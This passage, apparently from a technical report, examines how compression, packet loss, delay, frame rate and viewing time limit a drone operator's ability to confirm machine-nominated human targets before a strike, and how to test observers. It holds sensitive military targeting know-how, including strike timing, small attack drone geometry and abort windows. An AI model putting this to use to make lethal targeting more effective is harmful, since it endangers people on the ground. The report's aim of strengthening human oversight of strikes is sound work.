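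O'Shea and Jacobs (2006), in *Effects of image compression on sensor performance*, write that compression can reduce the bandwidth a sensor needs by a factor of 50 to 100 or more. Factors of 50 and 100 would reduce the daylight camera's video to 6.6 and 3.3 Mbit/s, so the 3 Mbit/s link requires compression by a factor of slightly more than 100.

According to Military Embedded Systems, large aircraft mostly use satellite links, while smaller ones rely on digital radio with limited bandwidth. Kopansky, Chaudhry and colleagues (2010) point out in *H.264 Format/Bitrate/Quality Tradeoff Study* that throughput from air to ground can also vary dramatically over short periods. If the 3 Mbit/s link fell to 1 Mbit/s for a few seconds, the daylight feed would have 0.04 bits per pixel, or about 9 bits per block. The operator might then have to confirm the nomination from a much poorer picture than they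 had a minute earlier.

Many small drones still send analogue video, whose detail is limited by the signal's bandwidth rather than by a bit rate. American standard television has about 480 visible lines and 4.2 megahertz of bandwidth, enough for some 440 distinguishable dots per line. Across the example's 140 m view, each dot would cover about 32 cm, nearly three times the width of a daylight pixel. As the signal weakens, an analogue picture gradually fills with snow, so the operator can at least see the problem, whereas a digital picture can look clean until data goes missing.

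### What a lost packet does

The link carries the compressed video in packets. At 3 Mbit/s, with a common packet size of 1,316 bytes, it sends about 285 packets a second, or between nine and ten for an average frame. If a packet is lost, the decoder cannot rebuild that part of the frame. The rest of the frame is also unusable unless the encoder has divided the frame into sections that the decoder can read independently.

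Many decoders fill the missing area with the same area from the previous frame. A moving person then seems to stop, or their legs seem to stay behind while their upper body moves on. The next frames contain only shifts and corrections to the previous picture. If that picture is wrong, the decoder drags old fragments across the screen until the next complete frame arrives.

If every 33rd frame is complete, so that one arrives every 1.1 seconds, data lost at a random moment damages the picture for about half a second on average. Sending complete frames every ten seconds would free bits for detail, but the damage would last about five seconds on average. Some encoders instead refresh a strip of blocks in every frame, which gradually renews the whole picture.

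Even a low rate of packet loss can affect many of the intervals between complete frames. These frames are 1.1 seconds apart, and about 314 packets arrive between them. If the link loses one packet in 1,000 at random, 27% of the intervals contain at least one loss. If it loses one in 100, the figure rises to 96%. Radio losses tend to come in bursts, which leaves more intervals undamaged but damages the others more.

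A patch of old video that looks normal is a greater risk to a confirming operator than a picture full of coloured squares, which anyone would distrust. If a man sets down a rifle while data is being lost, the feed may still show it in his hands. Marking the blocks filled from earlier frames would at least show the operator which parts of the picture to disregard.

Researchers have begun to account for lost data when predicting what viewers will recognise. The telecommunications standards body ITU (2025) recommends a model that estimates how often people monitoring driverless vehicles will recognise objects such as debris on the road. The model's simplest version uses the video's resolution, bit rate and frame rate, and information about lost packets. A version for checking target nominations in aerial video would need test data on people and what they carry.

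### The 1980 drone study

Agin and colleagues, mostly at Hughes Aircraft, wanted to know how far the Army could compress its drone's video before operators missed targets. They photographed model military vehicles, inserted the images into aerial photographs of upstate New York chosen to resemble the border region of central Germany, and ran the combined pictures through the compression unit.

Twelve staff members experienced with such pictures took part. Six looked for single vehicles and six for groups of ten. Each picture began with the target 3 television lines high and zoomed in over 15 steps to about 47 lines. At each step, observers said whether they saw a target and, once they had found it, which of five vehicle types it was. The researchers recorded the number of lines across the target at the first correct answer.

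| Bits per pixel | Compression | Lines for detection | Lines for recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 to 6.0 | up to 3.75:1 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| 0.8 | 7.5:1 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| 0.4 | 15:1 | 12.5 | 22.3 |

*Effects of Video Bandwidth Compression Processing on Operator Performance*, a shorter account of the study, reports that performance first dropped significantly at 7.5:1 compression for recognition and 15:1 for detection. At 15:1, observers needed 2.4 times as many lines to recognise a vehicle as they did with light compression. With the same camera, a drone whose operator could recognise a vehicle from 4,000 m under light compression would have to come within about 1,700 m at 15:1.

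Single vehicles were much harder to detect than groups, a difference hidden in the averages. Compression had no effect on the detection of groups of ten, which observers found at little more than 3 lines at every setting. But they found only 76% of single vehicles at 15:1 compression, even after zooming in all the way. A nomination of one person standing alone resembles the single-vehicle case.

A second part of the study is closer to the task of an operator who does not have to search because the machine has already drawn a box around a possible target. Six observers saw only a 58-foot-wide window of terrain around a single vehicle. They found the vehicle immediately at every compression level, but compression still made its type harder to identify.

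The ratios do not carry over to modern encoders. The unit compressed each frame on its own, so it used bits on ground that had not changed. H.264 can make an acceptable picture from far fewer bits per pixel. The order of the losses is more likely to carry over, because H.264 also discards fine, faint detail first, and telling types apart depends on finer detail than noticing that something is there.

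### Compression as blur, and the effect of a moving camera

An engineer can include compression in the TTP calculation by treating it as added blur. O'Shea, Jacobs and Espinola (2008), in *Effects of image compression on sensor performance*, tested how well observers identified targets in pictures compressed with two methods, each at two levels, and found that a blur set separately for each method and level predicted the loss in performance well. In the shared example, if compression left four ninths of the contrast at every stripe width, the average square-root term would fall from 3 to about 2 and the probability from 44% to 29%. The four ninths is an invented figure, and the real one depends on the encoder, the bit rate and the scene. Cha, Preece and Espinola (2009), in *Modeling of video compression effects on target acquisition performance*, extended the modelling to video.

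Thermal images may tolerate compression somewhat better than others. Hadar, Goldberg and Topchik (2008), in *The influence of image compression on target acquisition*, compressed stills with JPEG 2000 and found that observers acquired fewer targets as compression increased, but that thermal stills were affected less than animation images. Animation is a poor substitute for daylight video, though, so the result is weak evidence about which of the example's two feeds would lose more to compression.

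A blur value measured on stills can greatly underestimate the blur in video from a moving camera. For *Visual acuity, contrast sensitivity, and range performance with compressed motion video*, Bijl and de Vries (2010) ran the Dutch triangle test on compressed video. They used a colour camera on a motorised tripod to film triangles of various sizes and contrasts against a complex background. They showed the video uncompressed and encoded at 4, 2 and 1 Mbit/s in MPEG-2, the standard before H.264. The camera either stood still or turned at one of two speeds, which shifted the picture by 4.1 or 8.1 pixels per frame.

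The smallest triangles that observers could judge stayed about the same size under every combination of camera movement and compression. But observers became much worse at judging faint triangles when the camera moved and compression was high. Bijl and de Vries put their measurements into a model for military vehicles, which predicted that compression would shorten the range only a little for a still camera but greatly for a moving one. They suggest that MPEG-2 preserves detail at the expense of contrast.

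A camera with a narrow field of view reaches those speeds with very little movement. The example's daylight camera has 640 pixels per degree, so turning it at less than 0.2° a second shifts the picture by 4.1 pixels per frame. A drone circling a target has to turn its camera continuously, and even if it keeps the person centred, the ground behind them rotates and changes perspective. H.264 predicts motion more precisely than MPEG-2 does, which should reduce the loss, but a scene that is hard to predict still forces the encoder to round more coarsely.

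### Naming hand-held objects at set bit rates

The most useful numbers for a modern encoder come from a test of police, fire and ambulance staff, published by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) as *Video Quality Tests for Object Recognition Applications* (2010). Thirty-seven viewers watched clips lasting 5 to 9 seconds and had to choose which of seven objects each clip showed: a gun, an electroshock weapon, a radio, a mug, a drinks can, a torch or a mobile phone. The object either lay on a pedestal or was in the hand of someone walking past. Viewers saw each clip once and could not pause it.

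The testers filmed in high definition, reduced the video to 640 by 480 or 352 by 288 pixels, and compressed it with H.264 at five bit rates for each size. The table gives some results for the larger size, as percentages corrected for guessing. "Close" and "far" are the two distances from the camera.

| Bit rate (kbit/s) | Bits per pixel | Close, carried, daylight | Far, on pedestal, daylight | Far, carried, daylight | Close, carried, near-dark |
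|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.01 | 91% | 81% | 65% | 22% |
| 256 | 0.03 | 95% | 88% | 75% | 35% |
| 512 | 0.06 | 98% | 91% | 83% | 53% |
| 1024 | 0.11 | 97% | 97% | 74% | 56% |
| 1536 | 0.17 | 98% | 93% | 82% | 55% |

The 1024 kbit/s row has the same bits per pixel as the shared example. At the far distance, each pixel covered roughly 2 to 3 cm, close to the 2.7 cm the daylight camera achieves when zoomed in to 0.5°. The "far, carried" column is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the zoomed feed, and it suggests that observers would name hand-held objects correctly about three quarters of the time or slightly more. The dip to 74% is probably an anomaly, since viewers did better at both neighbouring bit rates.

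The test results are much less encouraging for the unzoomed camera. The far objects on pedestals each covered 23 to 78 pixels, while the person's entire body covers 47 pixels at 4,000 m.

Above 512 kbit/s, extra bits brought little improvement in any of the conditions with carried objects, because the size of the object or the light now limited viewers' performance. This suggests that at 0.11 bits per pixel, with H.264 and a steady camera, compression is no longer the main obstacle, and the operator would gain more from extra pixels on the object than from a faster link. However, the test cameras did not move. Given what Bijl and de Vries found, a drone's feed may need much more data before extra bits stop helping.

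Carried objects were harder to name than objects on pedestals. DHS attributes this mainly to motion blur. The hand also hid part of each object, and the far scenes with walking people had a 20% wider field of view, which made the objects appear smaller. In the Army's nine-person test, moving people were easier to identify than still ones, though the stills showed each person from only one side. Both results can be right, because walking reveals more about the whole body while making an object in the hand harder to see.

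At low bit rates, viewers sometimes identified objects better in video with fewer pixels. At 256 kbit/s, they correctly named 80% of objects on pedestals in near-darkness with the smaller format and 56% with the larger one. The smaller format had about a third as many pixels, so each pixel got about three times as many bits. DHS had no firm explanation for the result, and in a second round the scores were closer, at 62% and 53%. Still, an operator on a failing link has some reason to try a lower resolution.

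In that second round, reported in *Recorded-Video Quality Tests for Object Recognition Tasks* (2011), DHS gave 38 viewers the same clips and let them pause, replay and step through the frames. Nearly all their scores were statistically the same as in live viewing. The few gains came mostly at the lowest bit rates, so a second look may make up for some compression damage. Replay did not help when the object was too small or the scene too dark. For far, carried objects at 1024 kbit/s, viewers scored 88%, compared with 74% in live viewing, but the testers attributed this to the odd value in the live data.

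None of this tests whether an operator can identify a target that a machine has nominated. The viewers knew the seven objects, the camera was near the ground, and nobody had to distinguish a rifle from a spade. The video also had no packet loss.

### Newer encoders

H.265 (HEVC) followed H.264 in 2013 and usually needs about half as many bits for an equally good picture. At that ratio, the shared example's 3 Mbit/s would give roughly the same picture quality as 6 Mbit/s of H.264. Going by the DHS results, this improvement would help little when the camera is steady and the object is too small, but it could help considerably when the link weakens or the camera turns.

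Researchers now mostly judge compression by how well software finds objects. There appears to be no public test of how well people name hand-held objects in drone or thermal video compressed with H.265 (HEVC). *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are* (2026) describes an encoder for aerial images that concentrates data on small objects. For the same accuracy in detecting tiny objects, it needed 42.4% fewer bits than an existing encoder that favours selected regions, and also fewer than HEVC. It needed more bits for the same accuracy across objects of all sizes. *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision* (2026), a pilot study, combines HEVC video with separate JPEG stills of regions of interest. Infrared studies also focus on software. *Estimating performance limits for automatic target recognition in compressed video* used fifty mid-wave and long-wave sequences to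 test how H.264 affects recognition software.

Detection software's scores cannot replace tests on people, because software can detect a person from traces too faint for an operator to interpret. An encoder tuned to preserve those traces may also discard the texture that a human viewer relies on. Some encoders built on neural networks add plausible detail that the camera never recorded.

If the software runs on board the drone, it analyses the video before compression, while the operator sees what remains after compression and transmission. The software may therefore nominate someone because of a dark line across the chest that the encoder then removes. The operator cannot tell from the feed whether that line was a rifle, a strap or noise. To check, the operator would need the original pixels from inside the box, which are few enough to send. An area of 64 by 64 pixels at 12 bits each is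 about 49,000 bits, which the link can carry in less than a fiftieth of a second.

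## How delay, frame rate and viewing time limit the check

Even when a feed is detailed enough to show a rifle, its timing can limit what the operator can check. In the shared example, the operator sees everything 2 seconds late. On a weaker link, the picture might also update only once a second, so the operator would miss whatever happened between frames. A drone that flies past without turning its camera may show a person for only a few seconds. These problems need separate remedies, because more frames per second do little about a 2-second delay, and shortening the delay doesn't extend a three-second look.

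### Where a 2-second delay comes from

Each stage between the scene and the screen adds delay. The table shows one way the example's 2 seconds could arise. Only the satellite figure follows from physics; the others are invented, and real systems differ widely.

| Stage | Delay | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.03 s | Exposing and reading out one frame |
| Encoder | 0.30 s | Comparing frames and evening out the flow of data |
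| Satellite hop | 0.25 s | Distance |
| Ground network | 0.12 s | Cables, routers and relays |
| Receiver's buffer | 1.20 s | Waiting for late packets |
| Decoder and display | 0.10 s | Rebuilding and drawing the frame |

A geostationary satellite orbits about 35,800 km above the equator, so a signal sent up and back down travels at least 71,600 km. At the speed of light this takes 0.24 seconds, or up to 0.28 seconds if the drone and the ground station are near the edge of the satellite's coverage. A second satellite hop, to reach an operator on another continent, doubles the delay. A direct radio link over 50 km takes less than a thousandth of a second.

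Ground networks usually add little delay. *Latency issues*, a textbook section on operating machines remotely, puts the average round-trip time to Google in 2012 at around 100 milliseconds.

Most of the remaining delay comes from video waiting to be sent and then waiting in the receiver's buffer. The example's link carries 100,000 bits in the time of one frame, but a complete frame may need several times that. If it needs 600,000, it occupies the link for 0.2 seconds, and the frames behind it have to queue. The receiver then buffers the video so that late packets still arrive in time to be shown. A longer buffer reduces the number of frozen patches but makes the picture older when the operator sees it.

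Small drones that send analogue video straight to a nearby pilot don't use an encoder, satellite or buffer, so their pictures can arrive within a few hundredths of a second. A team can measure any system's delay by pointing the drone's camera at a running clock and comparing the time on the screen with the clock itself. It should repeat the test with the link under load, since queues and buffers can grow.

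### From confirmation to impact

During the delay, a walking person covers 2.8 m, which spans about 26 pixels in the daylight picture, or about 103 with the camera zoomed in to 0.5°. The information then gets older while the operator decides and the weapon flies. For example, the operator might accept the nomination 3 seconds after the decisive frame appears, the command might take half a second to reach the drone, and a missile might cover the 4,000 m at an average of 300 metres per second.

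| Moment | Age of the decisive frame | Distance a person could have walked |
|---|---|---|
| The frame appears on the screen | 2.0 s | 2.8 m |
| The operator accepts | 5.0 s | 7.0 m |
| The drone releases the missile | 5.5 s | 7.7 m |
| The missile hits | 18.8 s | 26 m |

A tracker or a laser spot can follow a moving person, so the missile may still hit its target. But other facts the operator established may have changed by impact. The person may have put down the rifle, been wounded or raised both hands. People nearby are a particular concern if the operator zoomed in to identify the target. The 0.5° view reaches only about 17.5 m to either side of its centre, so someone who was outside the frame when the operator confirmed the target could be beside it at impact.

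Latency accounts for only about a tenth of the 18.8 seconds. It matters more when an operator tries to call off the attack, as the law requires if the target turns out not to be a military one. If nobody can divert the missile after launch, a surrender at any point in its flight comes too late. Suppose instead that the operator can steer it away, but it must start turning 3 seconds before impact to miss by a safe distance. Latency adds 2 seconds, the operator's reaction 1.5 seconds and the command half a second, for a total of 7 seconds. If the person surrenders in the last 7 seconds of the 13-second flight, even an alert operator cannot divert the missile in time. Cutting the latency to half a second would shorten that period to 5.5 seconds.

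### Steering a camera through a delay

An operator who can't make out what a person is holding will zoom in or turn the camera, but delay makes both harder. If the operator turns the camera at 1° per second until a person off to one side appears in the centre of the screen, a 2-second delay means the camera already points 2° past the person. That is the full width of the unzoomed view and four times the width of the zoomed one.

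Turning more slowly reduces the overshoot. To keep it within a tenth of the zoomed view, or 3.5 m on the ground, the operator could sweep the view across the ground at no more than 1.75 metres per second, which is barely faster than the person walks. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* analyses the same limit in control engineering terms. A delay between the operator moving the control and seeing the result restricts how quickly the operator can make corrections without losing control.

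People usually respond to delay by making a small movement, waiting to see the result, and moving again. In an experiment with remotely controlled robot arms, *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* found that participants switched to this strategy once the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds. They stayed accurate but took longer. When the task forced them to keep pace, their accuracy fell substantially. Experienced operators did much better than novices. With the example's 2-second delay, three corrections would require at least 6 seconds of waiting, most of a ten-second decision.

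A low frame rate has a similar effect, because the operator must wait for the next frame to see what the last movement did. The US Army studied this, alongside video compression, for its drone programme of around 1980. *Application of Operator Video Bandwidth Compression/Reduction Research to RPV System Design* (Hershberger and Farnochi, 1981) reviewed the available experiments. In one, a simulated drone flew at 50 m/s towards a tank 3,000 m away, and participants had to centre the tank in a 2° view, the same width as in the shared example.

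Participants took 16 seconds at 30 frames a second and 61 seconds at 0.94 frames a second, while their average pointing error rose from 0.8 to about 4.5 milliradians. At 4,000 m, those errors correspond to about 3 m and 18 m on the ground. An 18 m error would put a person at the edge of the zoomed view, so zooming in would often lose them. Accuracy was statistically the same at every rate from 1.88 frames a second upwards, but participants kept getting faster as the rate rose to about 15 frames a second.

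Changing lenses carries the same risk. *Drone, Inc*, a study of drone warfare by the campaign group CorpWatch, describes a Predator camera with a 16–160 mm zoom lens and a separate 955 mm lens. Switching from 160 mm to 955 mm makes the view about six times narrower, so a person outside the middle sixth of the picture disappears from the screen.

Software can remove much of the delay in steering the camera. Hershberger and Farnochi describe an aid that shifts the existing picture across the screen as soon as the operator moves the control, leaving blank the part the camera has not yet sent. A second aid lets the operator freeze the picture and place a cursor on the target, and the camera then centres that spot. In a simulation of strikes on large fixed targets such as bridges and refineries, participants with either aid did as well at 0.23 frames a second as at 7.5. Without an aid, they acquired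 the target from about 6,600 m away at 3.75 frames a second, but from about 4,600 m at 0.94.

Another experiment showed participants about one frame every 8 seconds (0.12 frames a second). Participants with an ordinary rate control centred the target in 21% of attempts, and those with a switch that moved the camera in fixed steps did so in 8%. Participants succeeded in every attempt when they used a version that held the ground steady and marked where the next frame would be centred.

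These results came from targets that were stationary or moved on screen only because the drone was moving. If the operator in the example places a cursor on a walking person, the camera will centre on where the person was at least 2 seconds earlier. In the 0.5° view, the person would still be well inside the frame, but a motorcycle travelling at 15 metres per second would be at least 30 metres away and out of view.

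For moving targets, a tracker on board the drone can follow the object without waiting for the link. Hershberger and Farnochi report that, in a simulation with a tank on a plain background, operators who corrected the tracker's remaining errors did about equally well at 3.75, 7.5 and 15 frames a second. Tracking is harder in a crowded street. If the tracker jumps from one person to another as they pass, the operator will see the switch at least 2 seconds late, and may not see it at all if the frame rate is also low.

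### Which tasks depend on the frame rate

An operator needs very few frames to recognise an object that does not move. A parked truck looks almost the same in every frame, so unless the drone moves, the first frame shows nearly everything the operator will learn. Controlling something, or following one person among several, takes many more frames. The table compares experiments from Hershberger and Farnochi's review with later ones on drones and video games.

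| Task | Frames per second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising targets on the ground | 1 to about 24 | No reliable difference in distance |
| Detecting single vehicles in desert scrub | 1 to 30 | No appreciable difference in distance |
| Centring a tank in a 2° view | 0.94 to 30 | 61 seconds at the lowest rate, 16 at the highest |
| Identifying, tracking and designating targets from a drone | 2, 4 and 7.5 | Little difference between 4 and 7.5 |
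| Shooting a moving opponent in a video game | 3 to 60 | Seven times as many hits at the highest rate |

Very slow video delays even recognition, because the operator has to wait for the first frame. In the strike simulation, participants watching 0.23 frames a second recognised their targets later. The simulated drone flew 5,040 feet (about 1,500 m) while they waited for the first frame. Once the researchers allowed for that distance, the frame rate made no difference.

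Swartz, Wallace and colleagues ran the drone experiment in the early 1990s. Their *UAV Imagery Frame Rate and Resolution Requirements Study* used video from real missions to test how training, compression, frame rate and resolution affected how well operators detected, recognized and tracked military targets. It also tested tracking in a simulator. Reducing either the frame rate or the resolution made operators perform worse, though the two reductions did not affect the same measures equally.

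*On Frame Rate and Player Performance in First Person Shooter Games*, by Claypool and Claypool, gives figures from what appears to be the same work. Skilled operators worked with video at 2, 4 or 7.5 frames a second and at resolutions of 2, 8 or 12 television lines, presumably counted across the target. Swartz and Wallace suggested that 4 frames a second was enough for acceptable performance. Resolution only marginally affected performance overall, but it strongly affected how operators rated the picture.

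Resolution still matters to the confirming operator when an object is near the limit of what the picture can show, as a person spanning seven pixels is. In Claypool and Claypool's game experiments, players with opponents close by scored about the same at 320 by 240 pixels as at 640 by 480. But in *The Effects of Resolution on Users Playing First Person Shooter Games*, players also had to pick out a symbol about three times farther away, and they took noticeably longer at the lower resolutions.

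Frame rate had a much larger effect in the games than in the drone experiments. Players' movement improved sharply as the rate rose to about 17 frames a second, and their shooting did so up to about 25. The players had to react to an opponent who was reacting to them. Few confirming operators do, so these rates are too demanding a standard for looking at a person. They are more relevant to the pilot of a small attack drone.

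Chen and Thropp (2007), in *Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance*, summarise more than 50 studies and find strong support for a threshold of around 15 frames a second for many tasks, including perceptual ones. Performance on many tasks was still acceptable at about 10 frames a second. Viewers asked only whether a video was watchable tolerated 5 frames a second, which is a reason not to rely on an operator's opinion that the feed looks fine.

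The frame rate needed to identify an action depends on how quickly the action happens. *Imaging Rates*, a briefing on military video, applies the standard sampling rule that a camera must record at least two frames for each cycle of the activity. A walking person completes a full cycle of both legs about once a second, so showing a gait takes at least 2 frames a second. If someone raises and lowers an object in half a second, a feed at 1 frame a second will miss the movement about half the time. The rest of the time, the operator will see it in a single frame, in a pose that might look like aiming, lifting or waving.

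Experience can help people interpret video with a low frame rate. Claypool and Claypool cite an experiment in which 48 people learned to recognise sign language from video, and could do it even at 1 frame a second. The signs came from a known vocabulary and presumably filled much of the picture, which makes the task far easier than interpreting a distant stranger's movements. Still, the result suggests that operators who have to use low-frame-rate video would benefit from training on it.

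A low frame rate also makes it harder to follow someone through a crowd. At 1 frame a second, two people walking at 1.4 metres per second each move 1.4 m between frames. If they pass close to each other and look alike, the next frame may not show which is which. An operator who loses track can identify one person correctly and then confirm an attack on another. Robinson, Miller and colleagues (2007), in *Low- to mid-altitude temporal/spatial tracking requirements*, showed observers simulated aerial video of a town at different frame rates and resolutions and asked where a particular person on foot ended up. *Clutter effects on airborne tracking resolution requirements for urban vehicles* extended the test to a vehicle that meets others with similar infrared signatures.

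A higher frame rate also leaves less of the link's capacity for detail in each frame. If the example's daylight camera sent 7.5 frames a second instead of 30, the same 3 Mbit/s would provide 0.43 bits per pixel instead of 0.11. The real gain would be smaller, because frames that are farther apart resemble each other less, so the encoder predicts them less accurately. Fenimore, Yen and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of interpretability of 1080p30 and 720p60 motion imagery*, had image analysts compare video with more pixels at 30 frames a second and video with fewer pixels at 60. Neither was better in every case, and the analysts' preferences depended on the target's size and motion. For the person standing beside the track, fewer and cleaner frames are probably better until the person starts to do something.

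### How long the operator can look

The Army's models treat search as a race against time. Sjaardema and colleagues give the formula:

P(t) = P∞ × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

P(t) is the probability that an observer has found the target after t seconds. P∞, which comes from Johnson's curve, is the probability with unlimited time, and τ is the average time observers take to find a target they can find. A 1978 version estimates τ as 6.8 seconds divided by N/N50, so a target with twice as many cycles takes half as long to find.

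In the shared example, the daylight camera puts 3.4 cycles across the person and the thermal camera puts 1.7. With Johnson's detection threshold of 1.0, τ is 2.0 seconds for the daylight camera and 4.0 seconds for the thermal camera.

| Viewing time | Found with daylight camera | Found with thermal camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 40% | 20% |
| 2 s | 64% | 35% |
| 5 s | 92% | 64% |
| 10 s | 99% | 82% |
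| Unlimited | nearly 100% | 89% |

A nomination box saves the operator most of this search, on average about 2 seconds with the daylight camera and 4 with the thermal one, a useful saving in a ten-second decision. But the box adds no detail to the picture, so the chance of identifying the person in daylight stays at 13% by Johnson's averages. An extra minute with an unchanged picture would not raise it. More time helps if it brings new information, for example if the person turns around, picks something up or walks.

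The box also doesn't help the operator find people the software did not mark, so the operator has to search the rest of the picture for bystanders. If the operator searches for 5 seconds with the thermal camera, the model predicts that they will miss more than a third of these bystanders. This prediction is optimistic because the model assumes that the operator searches the whole picture, while the box draws attention to itself.

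Searching with a zoomed camera takes longer. The 1978 version multiplies τ by the number of camera views needed to cover the area (Sjaardema and colleagues print the time fraction upside down, which would make longer searches less successful). With a 0.5° view, the person spans 13.75 cycles and τ falls to half a second, but it takes 16 of these views to cover the original 2.0° view. The average search therefore takes about 8 seconds instead of 2. Each camera move also adds at least 2 seconds of delay, or about half a minute for all 16 views.

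When a drone flies past with a fixed camera, flying lower makes people look larger but takes them off the screen sooner. *Determining Human Perceptual Envelope in Fixed Wing UAV Surveillance* tested this trade-off at five altitudes and three speeds. A drone flying at 30 metres per second keeps a person in the example's 79 m frame for 2.6 seconds. At half the distance, the frame is half as long and the person is visible for 1.3 seconds. According to the search formula, this doesn't change the chance of finding someone, because halving the distance halves τ as well as the viewing time. Identification improves with the extra pixels if 1.3 seconds is long enough to make a judgement.

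Freezing the picture can give the operator more time to look. In *Comparison of relative effectiveness of video with serial visual presentation*, observers searched for military targets in aerial views of a forest, shown either as live video or as a series of stills that each stayed up until the next replaced it. They found more targets in the stills. A drone typically took 5 seconds to fly across one field of view, so when nothing moved, 150 frames of video contained almost the same information as one still. A frozen frame is therefore useful for finding a parked vehicle, but it removes the movement an operator needs to judge what a person is doing.

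### Small attack drones

Armed forces rarely publish how long operators look before they decide. For a small drone that flies into its target, geometry limits how long the operator can see the target in detail. The pilot needs a wide view to steer, but a wider view leaves fewer pixels on the target. A hypothetical drone might have a 1280-pixel camera, a 100° field of view and a speed of 20 metres per second.

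| Distance | Time to impact | Width of one pixel | Pixels across a 0.75 m person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 10 s | 37 cm | 2 |
| 59 m | 2.9 s | 11 cm | 7 |
| 13 m | 0.7 s | 2.5 cm | 30 |

At 200 m, this drone shows a person less clearly than the shared example's thermal camera does from 4,000 m. It matches the detail of the example's daylight camera only 3 seconds before impact. An operator would need 2.5 cm pixels to make out the thickness of a rifle, and the drone does not reach that resolution until 0.7 seconds before impact. Even a pilot with no delay on the link would struggle to recognise the object and turn away in that time.

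The pilot may not see those last frames. Radio links of this kind need a fairly clear path, and a drone that descends behind a building, a hill or a line of trees can lose the connection just as the picture becomes useful. If the feed fails at 200 m, a person is two pixels wide in the last frame the pilot sees, and can walk 14 m before the drone arrives.

In some designs, software flies the final approach. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and an onboard tracker follows it to impact without the link. This solves the steering problem and makes jamming less effective, but the human check ends when the pilot selects the target. If the pilot does so at 200 m, only the tracker can use the detail that appears as the drone gets closer. A second drone with a narrow field of view could let another operator identify the person before the first drone commits, but that operator would need a way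 to stop the attack during the remaining 10 seconds.

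## Testing observers and calculating how many errors they could catch

The probabilities given so far depend on thresholds that researchers measured with other cameras, links and observers. To find the feed limit of its own system, a team has to film people holding known objects, send the video through its own equipment, show it to observers and count the correct answers. The US Army has run such tests for decades, and *Guidance on methods and parameters for Army target acquisition models* (Teaney, Reynolds and O'Connor, 2007) describes the experiments behind the Army's V50 values. The ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for recognition tasks* (2016) is a general standard for testing what people can recognise on video.

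### Choosing and recording the clips

The test needs a question with a visible answer, such as "is this person holding a rifle?", and alternatives similar to those operators will meet. The software's record of false nominations is the best guide to choosing these alternatives. If the software mostly mistakes spades and pipes for rifles, half the clips should show rifles and the other half spades and pipes. In a worked example of a field test, Vollmerhausen and Jacobs start with eight vehicles and drop a truck and a light utility vehicle because these two look too different from the other six, which run on tracks.

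They then show each remaining vehicle from three directions at five distances, 90 pictures in all. They use distances that range from easy to nearly impossible, and warn against judging a system only on close-range results. Easy pictures are also needed to calculate the point at which observers are right 75% of the time. Bijl, Reynolds and colleagues (2011), in *TOD to TTP calibration*, reanalysed nine Army experiments with 33 simulated viewing conditions, and could calculate that point for only 10 of the conditions. In most of the others, several observers never reached 75%, even on the best pictures. For the shared example, a team might film at 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 m.

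Observers will use any clue that correlates with the right answer. Boettcher and colleagues tried to give all their clips the same background so that observers would judge the person and not the setting. Leszczuk and Janowski's *New Recommendation for Subjective Video Quality Assessment Methods for Recognition Tasks* describes a licence-plate recognition test filmed at a single car park in Kraków, where most plates began with the letters K and R. A viewer who knew that could get two characters right without reading them. Leszczuk and Janowski advise testers to limit their conclusions to the conditions they recorded. By that standard, a test filmed in a summer meadow is weak evidence of how well observers would do with video of a snowy street.

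The team then sends the video through the real encoder and link and records what reaches the operator's screen. It can play one uncompressed recording into the equipment at several bit rates, so it doesn't need a new flight for every setting. The camera should move in the recording as it would on a mission, because Bijl and de Vries found that compression does more damage when the camera is moving. Packets are lost at random, so the team should send each clip several times and use all the results.

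Someone who has watched a sharp version of a clip may also identify the rifle in a blurred version from memory. Leszczuk and Janowski write that the best protection is never to show anyone the same recording twice, although this requires many more viewers. With 40 recordings at four bit rates, for example, the team can divide the observers into four groups. Each group sees all 40 recordings once, ten at each bit rate, and each recording is shown at a different bit rate to each group. Randomising the order for each observer keeps practice and tiredness from favouring one bit rate.

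### Separating the feed from the observer

A good test minimizes the observers' own mistakes by training them, motivating them and giving them ample time. If observers can tell rifles from spades 95 times in 100 on clear video but only 70 times in 100 on the transmitted version, they know what a rifle looks like, so the detail missing from the transmitted video must explain most of the gap. The nine-person test used a 95% pass mark for this purpose, and the briefing and practice test took less than an hour.

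Giving observers ample time rules out haste as an explanation for their errors. But in that experiment each video played only once, so observers could still miss an answer through a moment's inattention. A test of the feed limit should let them replay and pause the clip. If operators have only ten seconds in practice, the team can run a second test with a ten-second limit and different clips of the same kind. The difference between the scores then shows how much the time limit lowers accuracy, a loss that a better camera might not prevent.

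Observers who pass the practice test may still not make an effort afterwards. Bijl and colleagues left out 5 of 150 observers, some because their data were incomplete and others because they scored close to chance despite passing the training. They thought the low scores were most probably due to a lack of motivation. A team can catch this by mixing clear clips into the session. Observers who start failing on the clear clips have stopped paying attention or need a rest. The team should drop observers only for failures on these clips, because dropping people who do badly on the transmitted video would automatically raise the average score.

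*Human perception testing methodology for evaluating EO/IR imaging systems* (Monfort, Familoni and colleagues, 2018) describes changes to the Army laboratory's methods that are meant to improve training and account for fatigue.

The observers do not always have to be operators. Leszczuk and Janowski report that researchers repeated the DHS test of hand-held objects with people who had no police or rescue experience and got very similar results, as long as they paid the observers. That test used ordinary video of familiar objects. Trained operators are the safer choice for thermal video, which untrained people find hard to interpret.

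Specialists tend to change the task to fit their usual work. If a tester asks an experienced operator whether a man is holding a rifle, the operator may instead judge whether to approve the attack. Leszczuk and Janowski recommend a trial run, typically with about a fifth of the planned number of observers, to find such misunderstandings before the main test.

### Letting observers say that they cannot tell

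Testers disagree about whether to offer "cannot tell" as an answer. The Army's nine-person test did not offer it. The 2008 edition of the ITU standard allowed "unsure" but counted it as wrong. Leszczuk and Janowski, who worked on the 2016 revision, discourage the option because some people choose it too readily, but they don't forbid it.

How readily observers say they cannot tell depends on their caution as well as on the picture. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Valeton and Bijl in which military observers tended to react to what they saw, while civilians waited until they were certain. A more cautious group would therefore report more unsettled cases from the same feed.

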